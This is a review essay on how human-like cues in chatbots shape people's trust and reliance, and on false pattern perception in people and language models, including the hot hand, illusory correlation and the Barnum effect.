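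The researchers had one model play the user and hold five-turn conversations with four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Each of the four answered 960 opening messages. Some asked directly for a human answer, such as what the model had most enjoyed doing as a child, and others invited one less openly. Three models, including the version of Claude under test, then read every reply and recorded which behaviours it contained, and a behaviour counted as present if two of the three agreed. (For first-person pronouns the researchers simply counted the words.)

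All four models behaved similarly. They mostly built relationships, for example by expressing empathy or validating the user's feelings. Validation and first-person pronouns such as "I" were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of each model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less common in those about careers or planning a trip. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models were similar because developers train them in similar ways, encouraging friendliness but discouraging stories about having had a childhood.

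For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-question test would miss them. A reply that contained human-like behaviour was also more likely to be followed by another. One possible reason is that a model continues in the style of the conversation so far, as expected from its training. But some conversations prompt such replies at every turn, so this pattern does not show that one human-like reply causes the next.

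In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had instructed the first version to behave in a human-like way often and the second to do so rarely. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people gave the first version an average of 4 and the second 3.25. People who used the first version also described it in words more typical of descriptions of a person. Because assignment was random, the difference in instructions caused the difference in impressions. But the instructions changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment cannot show which ones affected people's impressions, and it did not measure whether people trusted the model more.

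*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people judged whether a model in a dialogue seemed conscious. Its apparent knowledge mattered less to them than whether it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases such as "I might be wrong" can make a model seem conscious. Removing such phrases to make a model's writing less human-like has a drawback, because they can also warn readers to check the answer.

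The survey also found that the same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's. One user may find a chatbot's expression of sadness moving, while another finds it fake. Strong reactions in opposite directions can therefore average out to an effect close to zero.

### Voice and the word "I"

Voice has a more consistent effect than pronouns. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans interacted with a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People who also heard speech rated the program as more human-like and its information as more accurate. Using "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in only one of the contexts tested.

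*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations using the same two cues, with 1,530 participants. Speech again made the program seem more human-like and more accurate, while "I" had no general effect. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, saw the program as less human-like than older people did, trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate. But speech had much the same effect in every generation, including this more sceptical one.

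Speech is a fairly clear case of a cue that changes trust without good reason, because reading an answer aloud does not make it more accurate. The result for "I" is more surprising, since critics of human-like design often object to the pronoun. A chatbot that calls itself "the system" can still answer in full sentences and keep up a conversation, and those cues may matter more. People may also be so used to software that uses "I" that they barely notice it.

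Neither study shows that listeners acted on what they heard. A person can rate an answer about medication as accurate and still check it with a pharmacist. In the generational study, the oldest group, aged 58 to 78, was more likely than younger people to check information about medication and health disorders, while the youngest was more likely to check information about cooking. So the generation that trusted the program least was not always the most likely to check its answers.

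### Warmth, competence and empathy

Developers can make a chatbot friendlier without changing its purpose, either through training or by adding instructions about tone. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested how this affects users' impressions. They instructed Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, moderate or maximal levels of warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Fifty-eight people, who all knew they were dealing with an AI, each had 18 short interactions with the resulting chatbots and rated them after every second one.

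Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased ratings of its human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while raising its competence made no reliable difference. Competence affected trust more than warmth did, increasing it by 2.3 points over the same range, compared with 0.6 for warmth. Most of the gain came between the minimal and medium levels, and people trusted an extremely friendly chatbot almost no more than a moderately friendly one.

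The large effect of competence may be justified. Participants talked to chatbots that had been instructed to differ in capability and coherence, and if the less competent ones gave worse answers, people were right to trust them less. The effect of warmth is harder to justify. Participants also rated warm chatbots about 0.4 points more competent than cold ones, which suggests that they took friendliness as a sign of ability. However, a chatbot told to be cold may also have explained less, and ratings alone cannot rule this out.

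Another 57 people talked to chatbots that expressed different amounts of cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone else is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. If a user has just failed her driving test, "you may be worried about telling your parents" expresses cognitive empathy, while "I'm heartbroken for you" expresses affective empathy. Instructions to express more of either kind made the chatbot seem more human, but only more cognitive empathy increased trust, by about half a point.

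The instructions for cognitive empathy raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points, but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.3. The chatbot may therefore have gained trust by seeming more capable in general, rather than by seeming to understand people. Kadambi and colleagues also say that the most human-like chatbots appeared both capable and kind, but their statistics don't fully support this, because competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, alone or in combination with warmth.

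The researchers assigned some participants to talk about personal subjects (relationships or a healthy lifestyle) and others to talk about biology or American history. Those who discussed personal subjects also rated the chatbot as more human-like (4.1 against 3.3 in the warmth and competence group), but trusted it no more. The participants were young, averaging under 21 years old, and many came from one university's volunteer pool. If Cohn and colleagues are right that young adults are less inclined to see chatbots as human, older users might have given higher ratings overall.

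### Calling a model a companion

People also form beliefs about models from what others say about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each about five minutes long and shared most of their material. One explained how models work as machines, one described their uses as tools, and one presented them as possible social companions with intentions. The videos corresponded to Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour, and the companion video took his intentional stance.

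Participants then rated models on 40 capacities, using a seven-point scale. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They attributed more thought and emotion to models, but no more bodily sensation, which all groups rated near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings compared with watching no video.

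Some participants may have repeated what the video told them, so Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities that the companion video mentioned. The difference remained, and they found it again nine months later in a new group of people. The effect is real but modest. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities was only 2.15 out of 7.

Stone tried something similar with news stories, describing language models in either human terms or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the minds people attributed to them. The two results are compatible if a video arguing for a particular view can change people's beliefs but a few words in a news story cannot. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) found that leading people to think of AI as sentient raised their ratings of its mind more than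 leading them to think of it as autonomous. Thinking of AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening.

People who had watched the companion video rated their trust in models' outputs at 4.31 out of 7, lower than the 4.77 of people who had watched the tool video. If seeing more mind always led to more trust, the companion group's rating should have been higher.

### Does seeing a mind make people follow advice?

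A rating of trust is only an opinion about a model, while reliance means acting on its advice. The most direct way to measure reliance is to record a person's own answer, show her the model's advice and see whether she changes her answer. Colombatto and colleagues did this with their 410 participants.

Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the screen showed a choice attributed to ChatGPT, and the participant could keep their own answer or switch. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy and presentation. Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and the twenty other capacities, half of them before the task and half after it.

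The advice disagreed with participants' first answers on 39 per cent of questions, and participants switched in 58 per cent of these cases. Switching barely improved their accuracy, which was 62.7 per cent before they saw the advice and 63.1 per cent afterwards, because the advice itself was right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, one of them was right. Since they were about equally accurate, the advice was right in about half of the disagreements, and participants would have done about as well by always switching or never switching.

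People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched considerably more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may expect an emotional machine to be unpredictable or biased, and therefore a poor source of population figures. The finding about experience is the weaker of the two because it only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance, although a separate Bayesian analysis supported it.

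The researchers were mainly interested in consciousness, but they found no sign that seeing the model as conscious made people more willing to take its advice. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was slightly negative, at −0.10, so the ratings accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in switching. Their Bayesian analysis found that the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. They suggest that the opposite effects of intelligence and experience may have cancelled out, because people's ideas of consciousness include both.

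Participants who saw ChatGPT as more conscious also reported trusting its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they were no more likely to take it. Self-reported trust was still related to behavior, since participants who reported more trust in the advice on this task switched more often, with a correlation of 0.58. But a researcher who had only asked about trust would have concluded that seeing consciousness in a model makes people rely on it, which was not the case in this task.

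This matters for interpreting the experiments on voice and warmth, because they measured trust by asking people for ratings. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work with the same pattern, in which making an artificial agent more human-like affected people's reported trust more than their behaviour. They also cite experiments that point the other way, in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender and a voice, and were slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes.

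The advice-taking study is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments on voice and warmth because it did not control whether participants believed ChatGPT was intelligent. That belief may not be what made them switch answers. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT for a year has reason both to call it intelligent and to take its advice. Someone who knows little geography may be impressed by any source that offers an answer, and also be readier to abandon her own. To show that the belief itself changes decisions, researchers would have to change the belief and measure how people's decisions change.

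In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the same videos with 604 new participants. Participants watched one video or none, then answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. They were given answers and explanations from an invented model called Theta, which was correct half the time. Half of its explanations also contradicted themselves, for example stating that divers can explore the ruins and then that diving there is banned.

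The companion video again raised people's estimates of models' mental capacities, but it did not make them follow Theta more. People's final answers matched Theta's 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75 per cent after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video and 76 per cent after no video, differences small enough to be chance. Matching is a looser measure of reliance than switching, because a participant who ignored Theta and guessed would still match it half the time.

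The quality of the explanations mattered much more than the videos. People agreed with Theta 85 per cent of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62 per cent when it contradicted itself. They did not agree with it more when it was right, which is unsurprising because Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer. Readers who do not know the answer can still notice a contradiction, but a coherent explanation gives them no sign that the answer is wrong.

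The machine video did make people less likely to accept contradictory explanations. Those who had watched it agreed with such explanations only 57 per cent of the time, but were as willing as others to accept consistent ones. Learning how a model produces text may have encouraged them to read more carefully, though it would not have helped them with a wrong answer that was well explained.

Both experiments used factual questions with little at stake, and a source has no obvious need for feelings to provide population figures. But someone asking whether to leave her husband may be more inclined to take advice from a chatbot that seems to care about her. Colombatto and colleagues raise this possibility, but their task could not test it. The task also left out most of what makes a chatbot seem human, since participants saw only the name of a country, with no explanation, friendly remark or expression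 of sympathy.

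## Seeing patterns in randomness, and models that supply them

People also ask chatbots to explain things that may have no particular explanation, such as a run of bad nights or a week of poor sales in a shop. It is harder to check whether a few slow sales days mean anything than to look up a fact such as the population of Colombia. Psychologists were studying false patterns decades before language models existed, and researchers have since corrected some of the best-known findings.

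### Illusory correlation

An illusory correlation is a link someone perceives between two things when the evidence shows a weaker link or none. The psychologist Loren Chapman wrote about the effect in 1967, and in 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford proposed it as a source of stereotypes. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) summarize this research in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* and say that people overestimate the connection between two things when they can easily remember them occurring together.

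Suppose someone reads 39 statements, each describing a good or bad act by a member of one of two groups. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group has 9 good and 4 bad. Just under a third of the acts are bad in each group, so knowing a person's group doesn't help the reader predict how that person behaves. People still tend to associate the bad behaviour too closely with the smaller group. One explanation is that a bad act by a member of the smaller group is especially memorable because bad acts and members of that group are both rare. If so, people can come to think badly of a minority whose members behave no worse than anyone else.

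Mai and colleagues also describe a rival explanation, which the psychologist Klaus Fiedler and his colleagues call a pseudocontingency. On this account, readers notice that most statements are about the larger group and that most behaviour is good, so they associate the two. With only two groups, the result looks much the same, because overrating one means underrating the other by comparison.

### Streaks and the hot hand

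In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people expect a small sample to resemble the population it comes from more closely than it usually does, which they called "belief in the law of small numbers". *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) reports that this belief leads academic researchers to plan experiments with too few participants to detect the effect they are looking for. It also leads people who predict coin flips to expect too few streaks, so after four heads they may think that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

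Streaks are common in random sequences. Twenty flips of a fair coin include a run of at least four heads or four tails about 77 per cent of the time. Someone who doesn't know this may conclude that something other than chance produced the run.

The most famous example is the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief among players and fans that a player who has just hit several shots is more likely to hit the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University, most of whom took 100 shots from a distance at which the researchers expected them to hit about half. On average, the players hit 49 per cent of shots after three or more hits and 45 per cent after three or more misses, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". *Do Steph Curry and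 Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017) recounts the reaction of Red Auerbach, the president of the Boston Celtics: "So, he makes a study. I couldn't care less." Most academics accepted the result for the next thirty years.

The analysis contained a statistical mistake, which *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) explains with three flips of a fair coin. Each time the coin lands heads, you write down the result of the next flip, and then you work out what share of those results are heads. It seems obvious that this share should average one half. The table shows the eight equally likely sequences.

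| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two sequences give nothing to write down. The average share in the other six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42 per cent.

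Earlier flips don't affect later ones. The table contains eight flips that follow a head, and exactly half of them are heads. The shortfall appears only when we average the shares across sequences, because this gives each sequence the same weight however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail.

The 1985 study averaged the players' percentages in the same way. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a steady shooter who hits half of 100 shots would be expected to score about 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. A small positive difference is therefore evidence for a hot hand. When they corrected for each player's own hit rate, the average advantage after a streak of hits rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the professional league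 was 12 points above the median one in the 2015–16 season. In four other sets of shooting data, the corrected advantage was between 4 and 18 points.

Ritzwoller and Romano draw a more cautious conclusion. In tests of 26 steady shooters at the usual 5 per cent level, about one will look streaky by chance. After allowing for this, Ritzwoller and Romano found consistent evidence against randomness for only one Cornell player, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then hit 16 in a row. They also found that the available experiments were too small to detect realistic amounts of streakiness, so the other players' results do not show that they were steady.

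The original researchers therefore overstated the illusion, partly because they used the wrong figure for what chance alone would produce. Fans may still believe in a stronger hot hand than players really have. Miller and Sanjurjo think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that professionals sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there. According to Ritzwoller and Romano, existing measurements of what people believe are not directly comparable with measurements of how players shoot, so the size of any illusion remains unknown.

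The same statistical quirk can make a useless forecaster look skilled. Suppose share prices rise and fall at random, and an employer judges a forecaster by her success rate over three months. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that if she can choose when to predict, she can beat chance on average by predicting a reversal after every streak.

### Does losing control make people see patterns?

*Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments supporting the idea that people see more false patterns when they feel they lack control. In one, described by Scientific American, some participants received random feedback on a task, which made them feel less in control. All participants then looked at 24 grainy pictures, half of which contained a faint image such as a chair or the planet Saturn. Both groups found nearly all the hidden images, but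 the participants who felt less in control also saw images in 43 per cent of the pictures that contained only random dots (Kellogg School of Management, 2008).

In other experiments, participants who lacked control saw more conspiracies and more false correlations in stock market information. Whitson and Galinsky argued that a need for structure explained all these results.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding that people see more illusory patterns when their sense of control is threatened. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (Van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reported seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of agents, and found no effect of threatening people's sense of control. It also reanalysed earlier studies and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency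 for studies that find an effect to be published more often than those that don't. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) combined published and unpublished studies and found an average effect on conspiracy beliefs of −0.05 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) added six online studies that also cast doubt on the link.

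These failures are not quite decisive. In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) note that most of the replications changed either the method or the outcome measured. They also question the common method of asking participants to recall a time when they had or lacked control. These memories differ in other ways, including how emotional they are, so recalling them may change other feelings besides the sense of control. Still, the evidence is too weak to conclude that people who feel powerless are especially likely to accept a false pattern from a chatbot.

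### Models that find rules in random numbers

Language models produce false patterns too. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the philosopher Francis Bacon's "idols of the tribe", which include the human habit of seeing more order in the world than there is. The researchers gave five models available in spring 2025 the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked for a one-sentence explanation of "the regularity". Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one, and 200 were random, though in half of these each number had to be larger than the last.

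All five models explained every series that rose by equal steps, but they did much worse on the 100 unrestricted random series. One of these was 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. It would be wrong to say that these numbers alternately rise and fall, because the last two steps both rise. Some formula always fits any five numbers, but the researchers counted an explanation as an error if it did not fit the numbers. Some of the models' more inventive attempts involved atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone codes.

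The researchers then repeated the test with a request that let the model say the series was random. The table gives the share of wrong explanations for the 100 random series.

| Model | Asked to explain "the regularity" | Told that "random" was an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 17% |
| o3 | 48% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking version) | 69% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% |

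For four of the models, much of the problem seems to have come from the request. Asking someone to explain the regularity implies that there is one, and a person might guess too. Ishikawa and colleagues did not test people, so we cannot tell from their results whether models are worse than people. But users often ask questions that presuppose a pattern ("Why do I always get headaches on Mondays?"), so the models' tendency to supply one matters even if the wording causes it.

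Allowing the models to answer "random" helped less with series that almost followed a rule. In 3, −6, 11, −24, 48, each number is the previous one multiplied by −2, except that 11 should be 12. The models' average success rates across the three kinds of near-regular series were 34 to 42 per cent with the original request and 45 to 54 per cent with the revised one. Models may be more likely to propose a rule when one nearly fits than when none does, and in real data a nearly correct rule is also more likely to persuade a reader who checks only the first few numbers.

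The percentages are approximate because the researchers used o3 to judge the explanations, after testing it on 21 examples they had judged themselves. o3 rejected 48 of its own 100 explanations, which the researchers took as evidence that it had asserted patterns it could recognise as false. But the judging instructions also included how the series had been generated, information o3 did not have when it wrote the explanations.

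### Comparing models with people

Mai and colleagues compared nine models with people on three tasks. For each task, they recruited 100 people and collected 100 answers from each model. The newest model, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025.

In the community task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two groups, with the same numbers of good and bad acts as in the example of illusory correlation above. For instance, one squirrel shares his winter nuts, and a skunk steals a berry. Participants then chose which group they wanted a teammate from. The investment task was similar, with 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company and 8 good and 4 bad reports about another.

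In the conspiracy task, participants rated possible connections from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one scenario, emails between your boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before you learn that you won't get a promotion. In the other, the families of the owners of three competing construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices.

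Mai and colleagues define illusory pattern perception as the strength of the connection someone perceives minus the strength that the evidence supports. Since nobody can observe the perceived strength directly, they use a substitute:

score = response − neutral baseline.

In the community and investment tasks, the response is the share of choices that favour the larger group or company, and the baseline is one half. In the conspiracy task, it is the average rating, and the baseline is 4. A score above zero counts as an illusory pattern.

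| Task | People | Average of nine models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community: chose the smaller group | 46% | 15% | 4% to 32% |
| Investment: chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 6% to 66% |
| Conspiracy: average rating | 4.34 | 5.37 | 4.14 to 6.46 |

In the community task, people scored 0.04 and models 0.35. In the conspiracy task, people scored 0.34 and models 1.37. Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.2 gave an average conspiracy rating of 6.24, compared with 4.44 for the much older GPT-3.5.

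### Are the baselines right?

The scores are only as good as their baselines, and the 50 per cent baseline is doubtful. It assumes that readers have no reason to prefer either group when the proportions of good acts are equal. But a reader choosing a teammate wants to know how the next animal will behave, and has seen only a sample of each group's behaviour. If she starts by treating every possible rate of good behaviour as equally likely (a uniform prior), her best estimate for a group is

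(good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2).

This gives 19/28, or 67.9 per cent, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, for the smaller. Both estimates lie between the observed 69.2 per cent and one half, but the smaller group's is closer to one half because there is less evidence about it. The larger group is therefore slightly the better choice, and someone who has to pick one should pick it every time. But a reader who started out expecting 80 per cent of acts to be good would have reason to prefer the smaller group.

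The choice rates may also exaggerate the difference between models and people. Differing preferences among a hundred people can cancel out, whereas a hundred answers from one model may all reflect the same slight preference. A model that chooses the larger group 85 per cent of the time may therefore favour it only slightly.

A control experiment with four of the models gives stronger evidence. Mai and colleagues lowered the larger group's record to 16 good acts and 8 bad, or 66.7 per cent good, and left the smaller group at 69.2 per cent. With a uniform prior, the estimate is now higher for the smaller group, at 66.7 per cent against 65.4. The models still chose the smaller group in only 22 to 35 per cent of their answers. In a matching version of the investment task, three of the four models also preferred the larger company despite its lower proportion of good reports.

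The gap between the groups is only about one percentage point, and another reasonable prior can reverse it. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one good and one bad act to each group's record. Adding three of each instead puts the larger group ahead again, by 63.3 per cent to 63.2. But other controls support the researchers' interpretation. When both groups had the same number of statements and the same proportion of good acts, the models usually chose more evenly. When only the proportions differed, they usually preferred the better group. The models could use proportions, but often gave more weight to the number of good acts.

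Mai and colleagues set the conspiracy baseline at 4 because the scenarios contain no decisive evidence of a connection, but they can still contain suggestive evidence. If three competitors' families stay at the same place and all three companies then raise their prices, a reader has some reason to suspect an agreement, and a rating of 5 might be sensible. The human average of 4.34 is not a standard of correctness either, since people can be too trusting or too suspicious.

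The four models distinguished strong evidence from weak in this task. Their average ratings fell to about 2.6 when the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits. Ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision and the owners had agreed on prices. But several models rated the ambiguous cases close to 6 or above, which is hard to justify from timing alone.

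### Step-by-step reasoning and a reminder

Asking models to think step by step reduced the differences between models and people but did not remove them. In the community task, models had chosen the smaller group 31 percentage points less often than people did, and this gap fell to 20 points. In the investment task, the gap fell from 9 points to 6. The models' conspiracy ratings went from about 24 per cent higher than people's to 11 per cent higher.

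Mai and colleagues also tried a reminder prompt, an extra instruction to avoid the error, and reported results for three small open models. For the conspiracy task, the instruction was to outline other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and acknowledge uncertainty. Average ratings fell from 5.94 to 4.90 for Llama, from 5.12 to 3.80 for Gemma and from 4.14 to 3.44 for DeepSeek. This suggests that users can make such answers more cautious without retraining the model. But lower ratings are an improvement only where the originals were too high, and the DeepSeek model had started close to "uncertain". A better test would also check whether ratings stay high with the reminder when the evidence for a connection is strong.

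In the community task, the reminder was to work out the proportion of good acts in each group, ignore the totals and choose the group with the higher proportion. The three models then chose the smaller group 8 to 22 percentage points more often. The DeepSeek model split its choices evenly, while Llama and Gemma still chose the larger group about three-quarters of the time. These results are hard to interpret because the proportions were equal and the instruction did not cover ties.

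The researchers also altered the models' internal activity directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features that people can try to interpret, and found the ten features that changed most when they added the reminder. Pushing these features in the same direction, without the reminder, lowered Llama's average conspiracy rating from 5.94 to 4.48 and increased how often it chose the smaller group from 17 to 35 per cent. But adjusting ten random features also increased the latter figure to 29 per cent, so much of the effect on the community task may not depend on the particular features they identified.

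### From a model's pattern to a person's belief

Both research teams studied what models write, but neither showed people the models' false patterns and measured whether they accepted them. The experiment with the invented model Theta offers indirect evidence, since people usually agreed with a consistent explanation even when the answer was wrong, but its questions were about facts rather than patterns in data. Researchers could test directly whether people adopt false patterns by showing them random data, with or without a model's explanation, and asking them to bet on what comes next.

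A user can also end up with a false pattern when no single answer is unreasonable. Suppose a shop owner gives a chatbot a year of sales figures that vary at random and asks what affects them. The chatbot compares sales with the weather, using a test that has a 5 per cent chance of finding a link where none exists. It finds nothing, so she asks it to generate another answer, and this time it tries school holidays. She continues until she has 20 answers, each testing something different. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.36. The chance of at least one false link is therefore

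1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

or 64 per cent. It passes one half at the fourteenth try. If she keeps only the answer that found a link, it looks just like the result of a single successful test.

The 64 per cent figure assumes that the answers are independent, which they may not be. If all 20 compare the same sales with the same weather records, their results overlap and the risk is lower. If they test 20 unrelated factors, the figure is about right. The owner can compensate by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, she would accept a link only if chance would produce one that strong no more than 0.25 per cent of the time. This brings the overall risk of a false link back to about 5 per cent, provided she counts the answers she discarded as well as the one she kept.

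## Taking general statements for personal insight

The shop owner could check a false link against next year's sales, but she would find it harder to check a chatbot's remark that she is more sensitive to criticism than she lets on. She would probably agree with it, as would most people who were told the same about themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, in which people rate a description that fits almost anyone as an accurate description of themselves. The name refers to the circus owner P. T. Barnum, whose formula for success was to have a little something for everybody.

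### Forer's classroom experiment

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a trick Forer played on his introductory psychology class. His 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Forer had taken most of the statements from a newsstand astrology book.

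The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar in their sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

The students were mostly right about the statements, since 38 of the 39 thought they were self-critical and presumably they were. Their mistake was to treat this as evidence that the questionnaire worked. A statement that nearly everyone accepts will seem true whether the test behind it is good or worthless, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If a statement fits only one person in 20, a worthless test that makes it will be right 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a good test is right 80 per cent of the time when it makes the same statement. The ratio is then 16, so a correct statement is evidence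 that the test works.

Forer's students did not make this distinction. The number of statements they accepted was not significantly related to how highly they rated the questionnaire. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4.

The Barnum effect has held up much better than the politeness experiment with computers. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, Gonthier and Thomassin (2024) gave a short fake test to 2,269 psychology undergraduates, in five yearly cohorts, before their first course on psychological measurement. Eighty-five per cent rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 per cent said they would be willing to use it as psychologists.

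### What raises acceptance

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research that followed Forer. In several experiments, people rated a description as more accurate when they believed it was prepared specifically for them than when they believed it was true of people in general. A chatbot's answer to a personal question is likewise presented as prepared for the person who asked.

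People also accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones, though vanity may not be the only reason. "You are usually cruel" is less pleasant to read than "you are usually considerate", but it is also false for most readers.

General personality descriptions often include two-sided statements. One of Forer's was that you are sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, and 34 of his 39 students accepted it. Almost any reader can remember an occasion that fits one half or the other. But Dickson and Kelly only list such statements as a type and report no experiment that isolated their effect.

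Trust in the source has only a limited effect on how readily people accept a description of themselves. In one comparison, people rated a description from an inexperienced student 4.05 on average and one from a psychologist 4.38, which the researchers counted as equally ready acceptance. The source's status mattered mainly when the description was unfavourable. In experiments in 1972 and 1984, people accepted a computer's printout no more readily than a handwritten profile.

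When researchers asked students directly whether a general description captured them as unique individuals, the students said that it was accurate but would fit their classmates just as well. People can therefore recognize that an accurate description isn't specific to them, but it is unclear whether they do so without being asked. Some evidence suggests that a description can also change how people see themselves. After reading an astrological profile that called them dominant, people rated themselves as more dominant than did those whose profile had said the opposite.

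### Sentences that nobody meant

Sentences can seem profound even when, unlike general statements about character, they were never intended to mean anything. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had students rate sentences from a computer program that randomly combined fashionable abstract words in grammatical order, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." On average, students rated these sentences between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound".

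Any depth the students found must have come from them. One of them may have had a worthwhile thought while trying to interpret a sentence, but this would not show that the program had one. The result does not apply directly to language models, because they do not combine words at random and most of what they write has a definite meaning. But it does mean that a feeling of depth is weak evidence that a text contains an insight.

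### The chatbot as a psychic

Baldur Bjarnason, a software developer and writer, argued in his 2023 essay *The LLMentalist Effect* that chatbots reproduce a psychic's cold reading. In a cold reading, a psychic who knows nothing about a client makes guesses likely to fit, watches how the client reacts and builds on the guesses that succeed. The psychologist Ray Hyman, quoted by 18Forty, explained in 1977 that cold reading works partly because people are more alike than different and their problems arise from the same major transitions in life.

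In Bjarnason's comparison, psychics and chatbots both have self-selected audiences. Sceptics seldom go to psychics, and people who think chatbots are useless seldom talk to one for long. The setting also shapes what each audience expects. A psychic's audience has learned that messages from the spirits may be unclear, so it forgives mistakes. Publicity about artificial intelligence leads users to expect signs of a mind, while warnings that the technology is at an early stage give them a reason to excuse its errors.

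A psychic has to find out what the client cares about by trying statements on the audience until somebody responds, whereas a chatbot's user types it in. The client or user then searches her own life for something that makes each statement true, and accepts the statement because it means something to her. This is called subjective validation. Every success makes her more cooperative, and she asks questions that invite more successes. By the end she is convinced that the psychic has a gift or, in the chatbot's case, that the program can think.

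Bjarnason thought developers had created the illusion by accident and then fallen for it themselves, as some psychics do. He retold a story about an astrologer who delighted a client with a horoscope and later realised he had cast it incorrectly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the essay both "damning and correct" (Marcus, in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*).

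### Testing the comparison

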